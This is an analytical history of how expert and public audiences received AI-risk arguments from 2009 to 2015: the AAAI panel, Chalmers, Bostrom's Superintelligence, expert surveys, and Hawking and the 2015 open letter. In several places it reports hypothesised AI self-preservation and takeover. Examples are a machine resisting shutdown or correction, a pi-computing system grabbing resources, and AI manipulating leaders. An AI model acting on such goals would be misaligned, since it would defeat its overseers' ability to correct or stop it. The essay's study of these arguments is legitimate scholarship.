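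The panelists treated the criminal use of AI differently. The chairs knew of no case in which anyone had used AI to make malicious software smarter, but they still recommended research on defences. They evidently accepted that a danger can deserve research before there is evidence of it. They may have thought crime was a much more likely danger, since people already wrote computer viruses, but they did not set out the comparison.

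### A believer in the chair

David McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, did not share the scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with him in a July 2009 blog post, *The Singularity*. McAllester expected that computers would first become easy to converse with and that one would later improve itself repeatedly in an "AI chain reaction". He would not commit to a date but said that computers could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually.

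Fortnow disagreed because he believed no machine could achieve human self-awareness and reasoning. A commenter compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Fortnow's objection was philosophical, and his expertise in computation gave him no special authority on it.

"Overall skepticism" leaves room for a minority, so McAllester's view does not make the report false. It does show that experts disagreed among themselves, whereas the report's wording implied a split between experts and non-experts. It also makes the verdict harder to explain by the outsiders' low standing, because McAllester was a respected insider who expected self-improving machines, and he did not change the verdict either.

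### Reassurance reported as alarm

John Markoff, who had covered Joy's essay in 2000, wrote the *Times* story about the panel. The headline said that scientists were worried, and Markoff described the researchers as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI. Their doubts about superintelligence appeared later in the article. Fortnow thought it read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists another article, published in *New Scientist* two days later and titled "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?"

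The panel's credentials helped to publicise a fear that most of its members wanted to calm. Horvitz told The New York Times that some sort of statement was necessary because of "the rising voice of the technorati", and he compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven. Mitchell said that he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting made him want to speak out, mainly about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

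### The demand for an argument

The outsiders noticed the report late. In November 2009 the discussion site Less Wrong collected questions for *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (MikeGR, 2010), and Hanson asked why most academic experts in the relevant fields did not accept Yudkowsky's main claims. In the exchange that followed, Yudkowsky objected that the report listed no arguments, so he assumed that the panelists had made a snap judgment. He respected Horvitz but regarded the panelists as eminent scientists from outside his own field, and he wanted authorities to show their work like anybody else.

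Hanson found this arrogant. He thought world-class AI researchers almost certainly knew something about the future of AI that Yudkowsky did not, and that Yudkowsky had done little to find out what it was. Yudkowsky had not asked Horvitz for his reasons or written up his own case in a compact paper for a standard journal. Yudkowsky answered that senior researchers would probably ignore him however hard he tried.

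Yudkowsky was right that readers cannot check a conclusion given without reasons, and the chairs had promised a fuller report that AAAI does not seem to have published. But he too was doing boundary-work when he called the country's leading AI researchers outsiders to the subject of AI's future. Hanson's advice about journals was sound, though it assumed that their reviewers would have judged the argument on its merits.

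In their 2011 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what AI researchers believed. Hanson cited the AAAI panel as a sign that most senior researchers doubted a sudden intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said he would like to see the poll, because he could name researchers who took the opposite view.

### What Selman said six years later

Selman returned to the subject of the AAAI panel on 4 January 2015, at a private conference in Puerto Rico. According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), he spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on the session's discussion panel. Horvitz and Selman had both helped to organise the conference, which included outsiders in a discussion that the two men had chaired without them in 2009.

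In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the talk, Selman recalled that the AAAI panel had favoured careful study but seen no great urgency. He added in brackets that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that people had thought them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)".

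Selman's remark about outsiders is the closest anyone who ran the panel came to admitting a messenger effect, but it is ambiguous. He did not say that the warnings seemed alarmist because outsiders made them, and some, such as Kurzweil's confident dates, would have looked over-hyped from anyone. He also recalled the panel in gentler terms than the report he had signed, in which the chairs wrote of low likelihood and "overall comfort".

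Selman explained that for decades researchers had designed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was around it. Even Stanley, the driverless car that panelist Sebastian Thrun's team built at Stanford, drove "blind" in 2005. Once machines could recognise what they saw and heard, researchers could use all those older methods in the real world. Selman also credited deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units on a lot of data, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

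Better machine perception makes capable AI seem closer, but it is almost no evidence about whether such AI would resist correction. If it was enough to change researchers' minds, then slow progress had probably been the main reason for their scepticism in 2009, and they had never found a decisive flaw in the rest of the argument. In that case, changing their minds would have been a sensible response to evidence, but when they had told the public that the danger was unlikely, they would mostly have meant that it was not close.

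By January 2015 the evidence had changed, and an Oxford philosopher, several famous physicists and an AI researcher who had co-written the field's standard textbook had also given warnings. Selman did not list these warnings among his causes. They may still have had an influence, because people do not always know what persuaded them, and a scientist addressing colleagues would rather credit data than reputation.

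No one's forecasting record looked good after the intervening years. Selman conceded that AI researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning, and that many had abandoned neural networks. The central ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed far more data and computing power, which he took as support for Moravec's emphasis on hardware. Researchers had made light of that emphasis when Joy relied on it. But Yudkowsky and colleagues had also played down hardware, writing in 2010 that AI was primarily a software problem and that faster chips would not solve it.

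### Where the panelists went next

Selman was still interested in 2017, when he told Conn after another conference how exciting it was to see serious technical research on AI safety (*Bart Selman Interview*, 2017). Other panel members reached different conclusions. Horvitz funded a long-running Stanford study of AI's effects. In *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), he and Dietterich, then AAAI's president, argued that an intelligence explosion conflicts with known limits on what algorithms can efficiently learn and work out. They still wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control, even if they judged the risk very small and remote.

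Horvitz, Dietterich, Ng and Etzioni were all senior computer scientists whom AAAI had chosen to judge the same question, and all four doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Dietterich differed from Ng and Etzioni over whether a danger they all considered improbable was worth working on now. Ng publicly compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Etzioni surveyed AAAI's fellows to rebut Bostrom. Etzioni was a member of the panel but is not among the 19 people named in the photograph from Asilomar.

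## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence: a philosopher's argument before philosophers and AI researchers

The AAAI panel's chairs did not answer Omohundro's claim that a capable machine would have reasons to resist shutdown. Philosophers are trained to judge claims about goals and means, but by 2010 very few had looked at this one. In 2014 Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which set out the AI risk argument at book length. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and directed its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future. He had the credentials that Yudkowsky lacked, but like Joy he was not an AI researcher.

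### Chalmers brings the subject to philosophers

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, had prepared the ground for Bostrom's book four years earlier with a long paper, *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers wrote that most discussion of an intelligence explosion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, although one might expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to take great interest in it. He suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off. He also noted that I. J. Good's 1965 article was still little appreciated, even though Good had been an eminent academic.

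Chalmers owed something to the outsiders. He first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and he wrote the paper after the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit invited him to speak. His aim was to put the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false:

1. Within centuries there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
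2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers supported the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. For the third, he assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

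The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, then gave two special issues to replies. In his *Introduction*, Awret (2012), the guest editor, explained that he and Chalmers had wanted comments from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others. Chalmers answered them in a further paper, also called *The Singularity* (2012), where he listed each commentator's field and roughly sorted the 26 articles by how likely their authors thought an intelligence explosion was. Counting the 28 authors by field gives this result:

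| Authors | Think it likely | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 philosophers | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 AI researchers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 others | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Chalmers did not classify one philosopher, who had written about consciousness. The AI researchers were more enthusiastic than the philosophers, which the AAAI panel gave no reason to expect. But the table is weak evidence of opinion in either field, because Awret had solicited many of the articles and the AI researchers included Kurzweil.

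### What the commentators disputed

The symposium is better evidence of how academics argued. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements can approach a limit. If each new machine adds half as much intelligence as the one before (1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8), the total gain never exceeds 1, and there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every step had a fixed minimum size. This answers the formal objection, but the disagreement then becomes whether each machine could build a successor that much better, as Chalmers acknowledged.

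The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so machines could become much more intelligent without leaving it.

Chalmers complained that four of the seven wholehearted sceptics who replied to his paper had not really engaged with his premises. Awret read some of the replies more generously. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied both that the brain is a computing machine and that people could copy it, and the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design. These are objections to Chalmers's first and third premises.

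Neither Chalmers nor Awret mentions anyone who objected that a philosopher of consciousness had no business forecasting AI. Greenfield came closest to this objection in her commentary, *The Singularity*, where she offered some "reality checks" as a neuroscientist, but she gave reasons for them. In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, the philosopher Dennett (2012) praised the "impressive scholarship" of Chalmers's paper but was sceptical of its conclusion. He thought people would do better to worry about their dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

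Most of the philosophers wrote about questions already familiar in their profession, including consciousness, personal identity and whether people are living in a simulation. Two AI researchers and an economist wrote the only three of the 26 articles that were mainly about how to make an intelligence explosion go well. Chalmers had raised that subject himself. He distinguished a view he associated with David Hume, that values are largely independent of intelligence, from one he associated with Immanuel Kant, that a rational being can revise its values by reasoning. On the Kantian view, a sufficiently intelligent machine might correct a bad goal without help, whereas on the Humean view its makers have to get the goal right.

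Chalmers's *The Singularity* has 427 citations, according to the Australian National University's website. He had made the subject respectable for philosophers of mind, but there were still few philosophers working on its possible dangers.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book was mostly about that neglected part. Reviewing it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) identified two claims as the core of the argument. The "orthogonality thesis", which applies the Humean view to machines, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The "instrumental convergence thesis", which extends Omohundro's point about the chess robot, is that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful.

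One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The digits never end, so more computers would always help it. Together, the two theses support the second and third steps of the AI risk argument, that a machine's goals may differ from its makers' and that it will have reasons to resist correction.

Bostrom also gave the intelligence explosion a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, which he called "optimization power", divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called "recalcitrance". Suppose the system has taken over its own improvement, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. Then

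dI/dt = cI / R,

where *c* is a constant and *R* is the recalcitrance. If *R* stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If *R* rises faster than that, growth slows down. The formula does not settle which of these will happen, and Bostrom's critics concentrated on that point.

Brundage collected several of their objections. Hanson repeated that intelligence is a collection of many skills, with no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher who later warned about AI risk himself, suggested that AI might hit a "wall" of growing complexity that also limits human intelligence.

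David Thorstad, a philosopher, developed the case against explosive growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Chipmakers, for example, needed many times more researchers than in the early 1970s to keep computing power growing at the same rate. He also expected physical limits on computing and bottlenecks, since a process can go no faster than its slowest part. He examined Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences and concluded that neither overcame these doubts. In terms of the formula, Thorstad thinks *R* will rise steeply.

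He published an early version of his criticism through another Oxford institute, so neither side could claim the university's authority. He was criticising a premise, and his objection depends on how research productivity changes when machines do the research, which is more a question of measurement than of philosophy. Much of the AI risk argument holds even if he is right, because a machine that took several decades to become more capable than people could still have the wrong goals.

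### Searle's review

The best-known philosopher to review the book was John Searle, who had been talking with Kurzweil in the hotel bar where Joy's alarm began. His review appeared in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". Searle had argued since 1980 that a program can behave as if it understands something without understanding anything, and he applied the same reasoning to Bostrom:

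1. Superintelligent computers would set out to destroy people only if they had a real motive.
2. Nothing can have a real motive without consciousness.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Computers that rise up and kill people "all by themselves" are therefore not a real danger.

He likewise said that Deep Blue did not literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of the board, the pieces or anything else.

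In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), MIRI replied that people whose lives depended on beating Deep Blue, the computer that defeated Kasparov, would care how good its moves were, not whether it met somebody's definition of a chess player. MIRI also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code with no malicious intent. The computer scientist Hibbard (2014) made the same point in his *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, arguing that the danger lies in what a machine does, not in whether it is conscious.

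This reply is convincing because Searle's first claim fails. The pi machine would take resources that people need if it simply chose whatever actions produced more digits. Bostrom had written that his definition of superintelligence took no position on consciousness, and he set the question aside as irrelevant in a footnote that named Searle. Chalmers had taken the same precaution in 2010 by measuring intelligence only by behaviour.

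Searle, too, disputed a premise rather than Bostrom's credentials, but Bostrom did not hold that premise. Searle had spent decades working on consciousness, and this expertise seems to have led him to misread the book as another claim about it.

He also told readers that Bostrom expected intelligent computers "soon". Bostrom in fact thought that most AI researchers' forecasts left too little room for late dates. This misreading was common enough for the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) to address it. The article said that human-level AI would probably arrive later than AI scientists expected, but that safety work should start early because it would probably take decades.

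Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, engaged more directly with the second step. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) denied that making a machine behave ethically is an especially hard problem, and he described Bostrom's superintelligence as "almost omnipotent". MIRI objected in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom had not claimed anything that strong. MIRI was not neutral, since Yudkowsky had co-founded it and Bostrom drew on his work. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Davis's review, so a philosopher's book received an answer in one of the field's main journals, which was more attention than the AAAI panel had given Omohundro's paper.

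### The survey of 2012–13

While writing the book, Bostrom tried to find out what experts thought. He and Vincent Müller, another philosopher, emailed a short questionnaire to 549 people and received 170 answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They approached four groups:

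- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI.
- **AGI:** people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, held in Oxford in December 2012.
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

Respondents had to assume that such machines would one day exist and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last three columns give the average probability in each group.

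| Group | Answers | Response rate | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 13% | 18% | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom noticed that the two groups they called "theoretical", PT-AI and AGI, rated existential catastrophe two to four times as likely as the two "technical" groups did. These figures are not enough to conclude that philosophers worry about AI and engineers do not.

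The survey's groups do not correspond to disciplines. Of the 170 respondents, 107 named computer science as their main field and only 20 named philosophy. The most worried group was AGI, and Müller and Bostrom say the vast majority of its members did technical work. They wanted to build general AI and expected it to have enormous effects, good or bad. They gave a 28% probability to an "extremely good" outcome and 24% to an "extremely bad" one, compared with 20% and 8% among the most-cited authors.

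Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences that the PT-AI and AGI groups attended, so those respondents knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom thought most people in the other two groups would not have heard of them. They put their names on the invitation and wrote in it that Bostrom would use the answers in his book on superintelligence. People who knew them were much more likely to reply, and people who had travelled to a conference on general AI already took the subject seriously. The PT-AI and AGI groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers, so they have the most weight in the overall average of 18%. If each group counted equally, the average would be 14%.

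The technical groups were very small. In a group of 26, one person who answers 100% instead of 0% raises the average by almost four points, so three such people could have raised the Greek figure from 6% to about 18%. Nine in ten of the Greek association's members did not answer. To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails urging 28 of them from PT-AI and TOP100 to respond, and got three more replies.

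The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, let them print his refusal to answer the questionnaire. He called it biased and a waste of time, and said that talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Of all the philosophers' responses, this one, directed at two fellow philosophers, comes closest to attacking the speakers' competence.

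The survey does show that researchers outside Bostrom's circle were also concerned. Even the Greek researchers who replied put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five, assuming the machines would exist. AI researchers had disagreed about this risk for 40 years before Bostrom asked them. Müller and Bostrom quote the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1973 described a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial.

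### Etzioni's one question

Oren Etzioni, who had been a member of the AAAI panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by a research group that collects such forecasts, gives the wording. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

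| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed in such a threat. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.

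Etzioni's conclusion does not follow, because he asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence but not whether it would be dangerous. Only the answer "never" rules out a threat, and 20 of the 80 fellows gave it. The other 60 expected superintelligence at some point, and their answers don't show whether they thought it would be harmless or had an even chance of ending in extinction.

Etzioni's results don't conflict with Bostrom's. In Bostrom's survey, the typical respondent among the most-cited authors gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and then only even odds of superintelligence within another 30 years. Someone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 survey. Yet the same group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21% on average.

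Etzioni had shown that leading AI researchers did not expect superintelligence soon. That was worth telling a public that had read alarming headlines, and it would have been an answer to anyone who called the danger imminent.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had been one of the 54, and he was surprised to be counted among the unworried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked experts about the threat. More than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Dafoe and Russell also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and added that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore climate change too. They recalled that Ernest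 Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the logic, but their own evidence was thin, since more than half of 29 people may be as few as 15. They also listed Turing, Wiener, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as people who had pointed to the risks, which is the kind of appeal to names they were criticising. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, described Dafoe as one of its research associates when it announced the article, but his byline did not mention the connection.

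Etzioni had also quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell called the article an ad hominem attack. In his reply of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for the quotation, saying that he had not meant to endorse the comparison and that Bostrom had graciously accepted an apology by email. He did not withdraw his reading of the survey, and said that scientists should judge claims about AI risk from data and that his article had supplied some. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left their other differences to be settled over time.

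The attack on the speaker therefore came from AI researchers, not philosophers. Yorick Wilks, another AI researcher, made a milder criticism of the same kind in a public lecture, *Danger Ahead with AI*. Wilks (2019) proposed to argue that science fiction had helped motivate Bostrom's revival of the idea. That may be true, but an idea's origin does not show whether it is right.

### Argument, Oxford or endorsements

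*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, unlike Bostrom's earlier academic writing on the subject. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2003, he answered five critics of his claim that machines had a substantial chance of outsmarting humans within 50 years. He was already at Oxford then, so the university's name cannot have been enough by itself to win him a wide readership. It probably helped the book get a serious reading, since *The New York Review of Books* had Searle review it but not the blog posts in which Yudkowsky had made many of the same points.

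Bostrom's book was also better than earlier work on the subject. Brundage thought it was thin on policy and hardly settled whether a sudden takeover was plausible, but he judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it. Dafoe and Russell attributed its impact to its clear explanation of why superintelligence might go badly. Reviewers such as Davis responded to Bostrom's argument rather than his academic post.

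The general public mostly heard about the book from other people. Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended it, which brought it readers but also made it easier to dismiss. Brundage cites several articles whose headlines name the endorsers instead of Bostrom, including "Why Elon Musk is right and wrong about AI", "7 Reasons Elon Musk Is Wrong" and "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". He found that many such articles tried to refute the endorsers by listing what current AI could not do. They missed Bostrom's point that safety is hard enough to justify serious research now, even if highly intelligent AI is decades away. MIRI had the same complaint about the response to Stephen Hawking, who had co-written a newspaper article on the danger in May 2014. Readers remembered his fear but forgot the reasons for it. BioEdge's report on Etzioni's survey contrasted "celebrities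 like Tesla boss Elon Musk and Bill Gates" with experts in AI.

Musk also gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, including $1.5 million towards a centre that Bostrom led. Joy's essay had attracted attention but had not led to such a programme. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Bostrom said that he had written the book with no particular audience in mind and that its first aim, to draw attention to the problem, had been met. He was more worried that AI developers might feel accused, band together and deny any risk.

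The book's timing makes it even harder to separate the causes of its reception. It came out as machine perception was starting to work, which Selman gave as the main reason AI researchers were changing their minds. A philosopher with the same post, publisher and admirers might have had a less favorable reception in 2004.

These endorsements were weak evidence. Musk and Gates had no special knowledge of whether a superintelligent machine would resist correction, and in recommending the book they were partly passing on Bostrom's opinion. On Goldman's account, a listener has little reason to count them as separate witnesses. Some listeners did so anyway. A writer at Econlib, who said he knew nothing about AI, refused to be reassured until Hawking, Musk, Gates, Bostrom "and all the other experts" were reassured, although none of the four he named was an AI researcher.

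## Stephen Hawking and other physicists, 2014–15

While AI researchers argued about what their own field believed, much of the public heard the warning from Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist who wrote *A Brief History of Time*. Between May 2014 and January 2015, he co-wrote a newspaper article about the danger, discussed it in a BBC interview and signed an open letter. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who later disputed Etzioni's survey, co-wrote the article and was the letter's first listed signatory. Most reporters still led with Hawking, which made it easy for critics to reply that the people worried about AI did not work in the field.

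### One AI researcher and three physicists

In *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, Russell told Ford how the article began. National Public Radio had asked him to discuss *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI professor. Russell was living in Paris, where the film was not yet showing, so he watched it during a stopover in Boston. He was surprised to see his own Berkeley department on screen, and sank into his seat when an anti-AI terrorist shot the professor. He, Hawking and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, then wrote the article, which looked like a film review.

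*The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* on 1 May 2014. Its four authors pointed to self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri, and expected later achievements to dwarf them. They argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being organised into something that computes better than a brain. Citing I. J. Good, they wrote that such a machine could keep improving its own design. They imagined it outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people could not understand, and they complained that hardly anyone outside four nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

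The article covers the first and fourth steps of the AI risk argument: that people can build machines more capable than themselves, and that such machines could defeat attempts to control them. It does not explain why a machine's goals would differ from its makers' or why the machine would resist correction. Readers new to the subject had to take those two claims on trust, so it mattered who they thought had written the article.

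*The Independent* put only Hawking's name in its headline and listed all four authors in a note at the end of the article. Deccan Chronicle's *Dr Stephen Hawking warns on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentioned no other author. Latin Post's *Physicist Stephen Hawking Says Artificial Intelligence (AI) Could Bring Sudden End to Humankind* (2014) presented the article as his opinion piece, while TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) credited "Hawking and three colleagues". Even Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which knew the field well, attributed the article to Hawking alone.

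Some outlets named Russell, though never in the headline. Haynes's story for the news agency UPI, *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*, called him a computer science professor. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* also identified him as a computer scientist. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* called him, Tegmark and Wilczek "leading scientists", so its readers could not tell that one of them worked on AI.

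All four authors shared the same text, so its wording cannot explain why Hawking got the credit. Expertise in AI would have favoured Russell, and formal honours would have favoured Wilczek, who had a Nobel prize in physics. Reporters evidently chose the most famous name. This is good evidence that a speaker's fame affects attention, but it does not show that fame made the argument more convincing to readers.

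The authors were not independent either, because some of them had ties to two of the four institutes that the article praised. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to a notice by Moss (2014) for Cambridge's philosophy faculty. Tegmark had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute that March, according to Rose's *When Machines Run Amok*. The article's closing note did not mention these connections.

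### The BBC interview

On 2 December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about his new speech system, which learned his habits and suggested his next words. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he thought it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. His reasoning was closer to Moravec's story of superior robots displacing people than to Omohundro's account of a machine protecting its goal.

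The BBC sought a contrasting opinion from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chat program Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to remain in charge for "a decently long time". But he also said that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help, ignore or destroy them, so he disagreed with Hawking less than his role in the story suggested.

The Conversation credited Hawking with reviving the debate, although Bostrom's book had come out only months before. Russell had also just made the case on Edge, a website where scientists discuss ideas. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports his view that it is enough to argue convincingly for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that AI will end the world, without proving that it will. He conceded that critics had refuted many weak arguments, but he pointed to stronger ones, including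 Omohundro's.

Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, gave similar warnings within a few weeks of each other, and AI capabilities were the same both times. Russell explained more of his reasoning, but Hawking's warning was a sentence short enough for a headline, and it reached the BBC's much larger audience. The comparison is too uneven to show how much Hawking's name contributed to the difference in reception.

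### A mild letter and its headlines

A month later the Future of Life Institute held the Puerto Rico conference where Selman spoke about researchers changing their minds. The institute kept reporters out so that people could speak candidly. On 11 January 2015 it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which anyone could sign.

The letter lists recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and other tasks, and calls for research on gaining AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its firmest sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It also cites the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as an earlier effort of the same kind. The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "superintelligence" or "extinction", though an accompanying document on research priorities discusses superintelligence,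 along with privacy, autonomous weapons and driverless cars.

Sorting the first 50 names on the institute's list of prominent signatories by the descriptions given there produces this count:

| Field | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI researchers and leaders of AI companies | 35 |
| Other technology founders and investors | 5 |
| Staff of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute | 4 |
| Physics and astronomy | 2 |
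| Philosophy | 2 |
| Economics and cognitive science | 2 |

The first 35 names on the letter are the 35 people from AI. Elon Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th. The institute chose that order, and its announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), shows that it wanted the public to see the letter as coming from AI's own experts. When the AAAI's magazine printed the text that December, it credited ten AI researchers and company founders (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) and no physicists.

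Newspapers reversed the order. Griffin (2015), in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, named no AI researcher, though he mentioned Google and the AI company DeepMind. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015) presented a call for research as a deal to save humanity. The news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) had a calmer headline but still began its list of signatories with Hawking, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Musk. The University of Washington had its own computer science professor to write about, but its article *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) also mentioned Hawking and Musk.

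The alarm had causes besides fame. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), a story for the technology site CNET, credited the letter to AI experts and was just as dramatic. The *New York Times* had also reported the AAAI panel's reassurance as worry in 2009, when Hawking was not involved.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked this coverage and called Musk and Hawking "the collective voice of AI panic". Selman told the magazine that the institute's letter was meant to calm people and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. After Musk announced his $10 million gift to the institute, the magazine added a note admitting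 that it might have underplayed the institute's interest in the subject.

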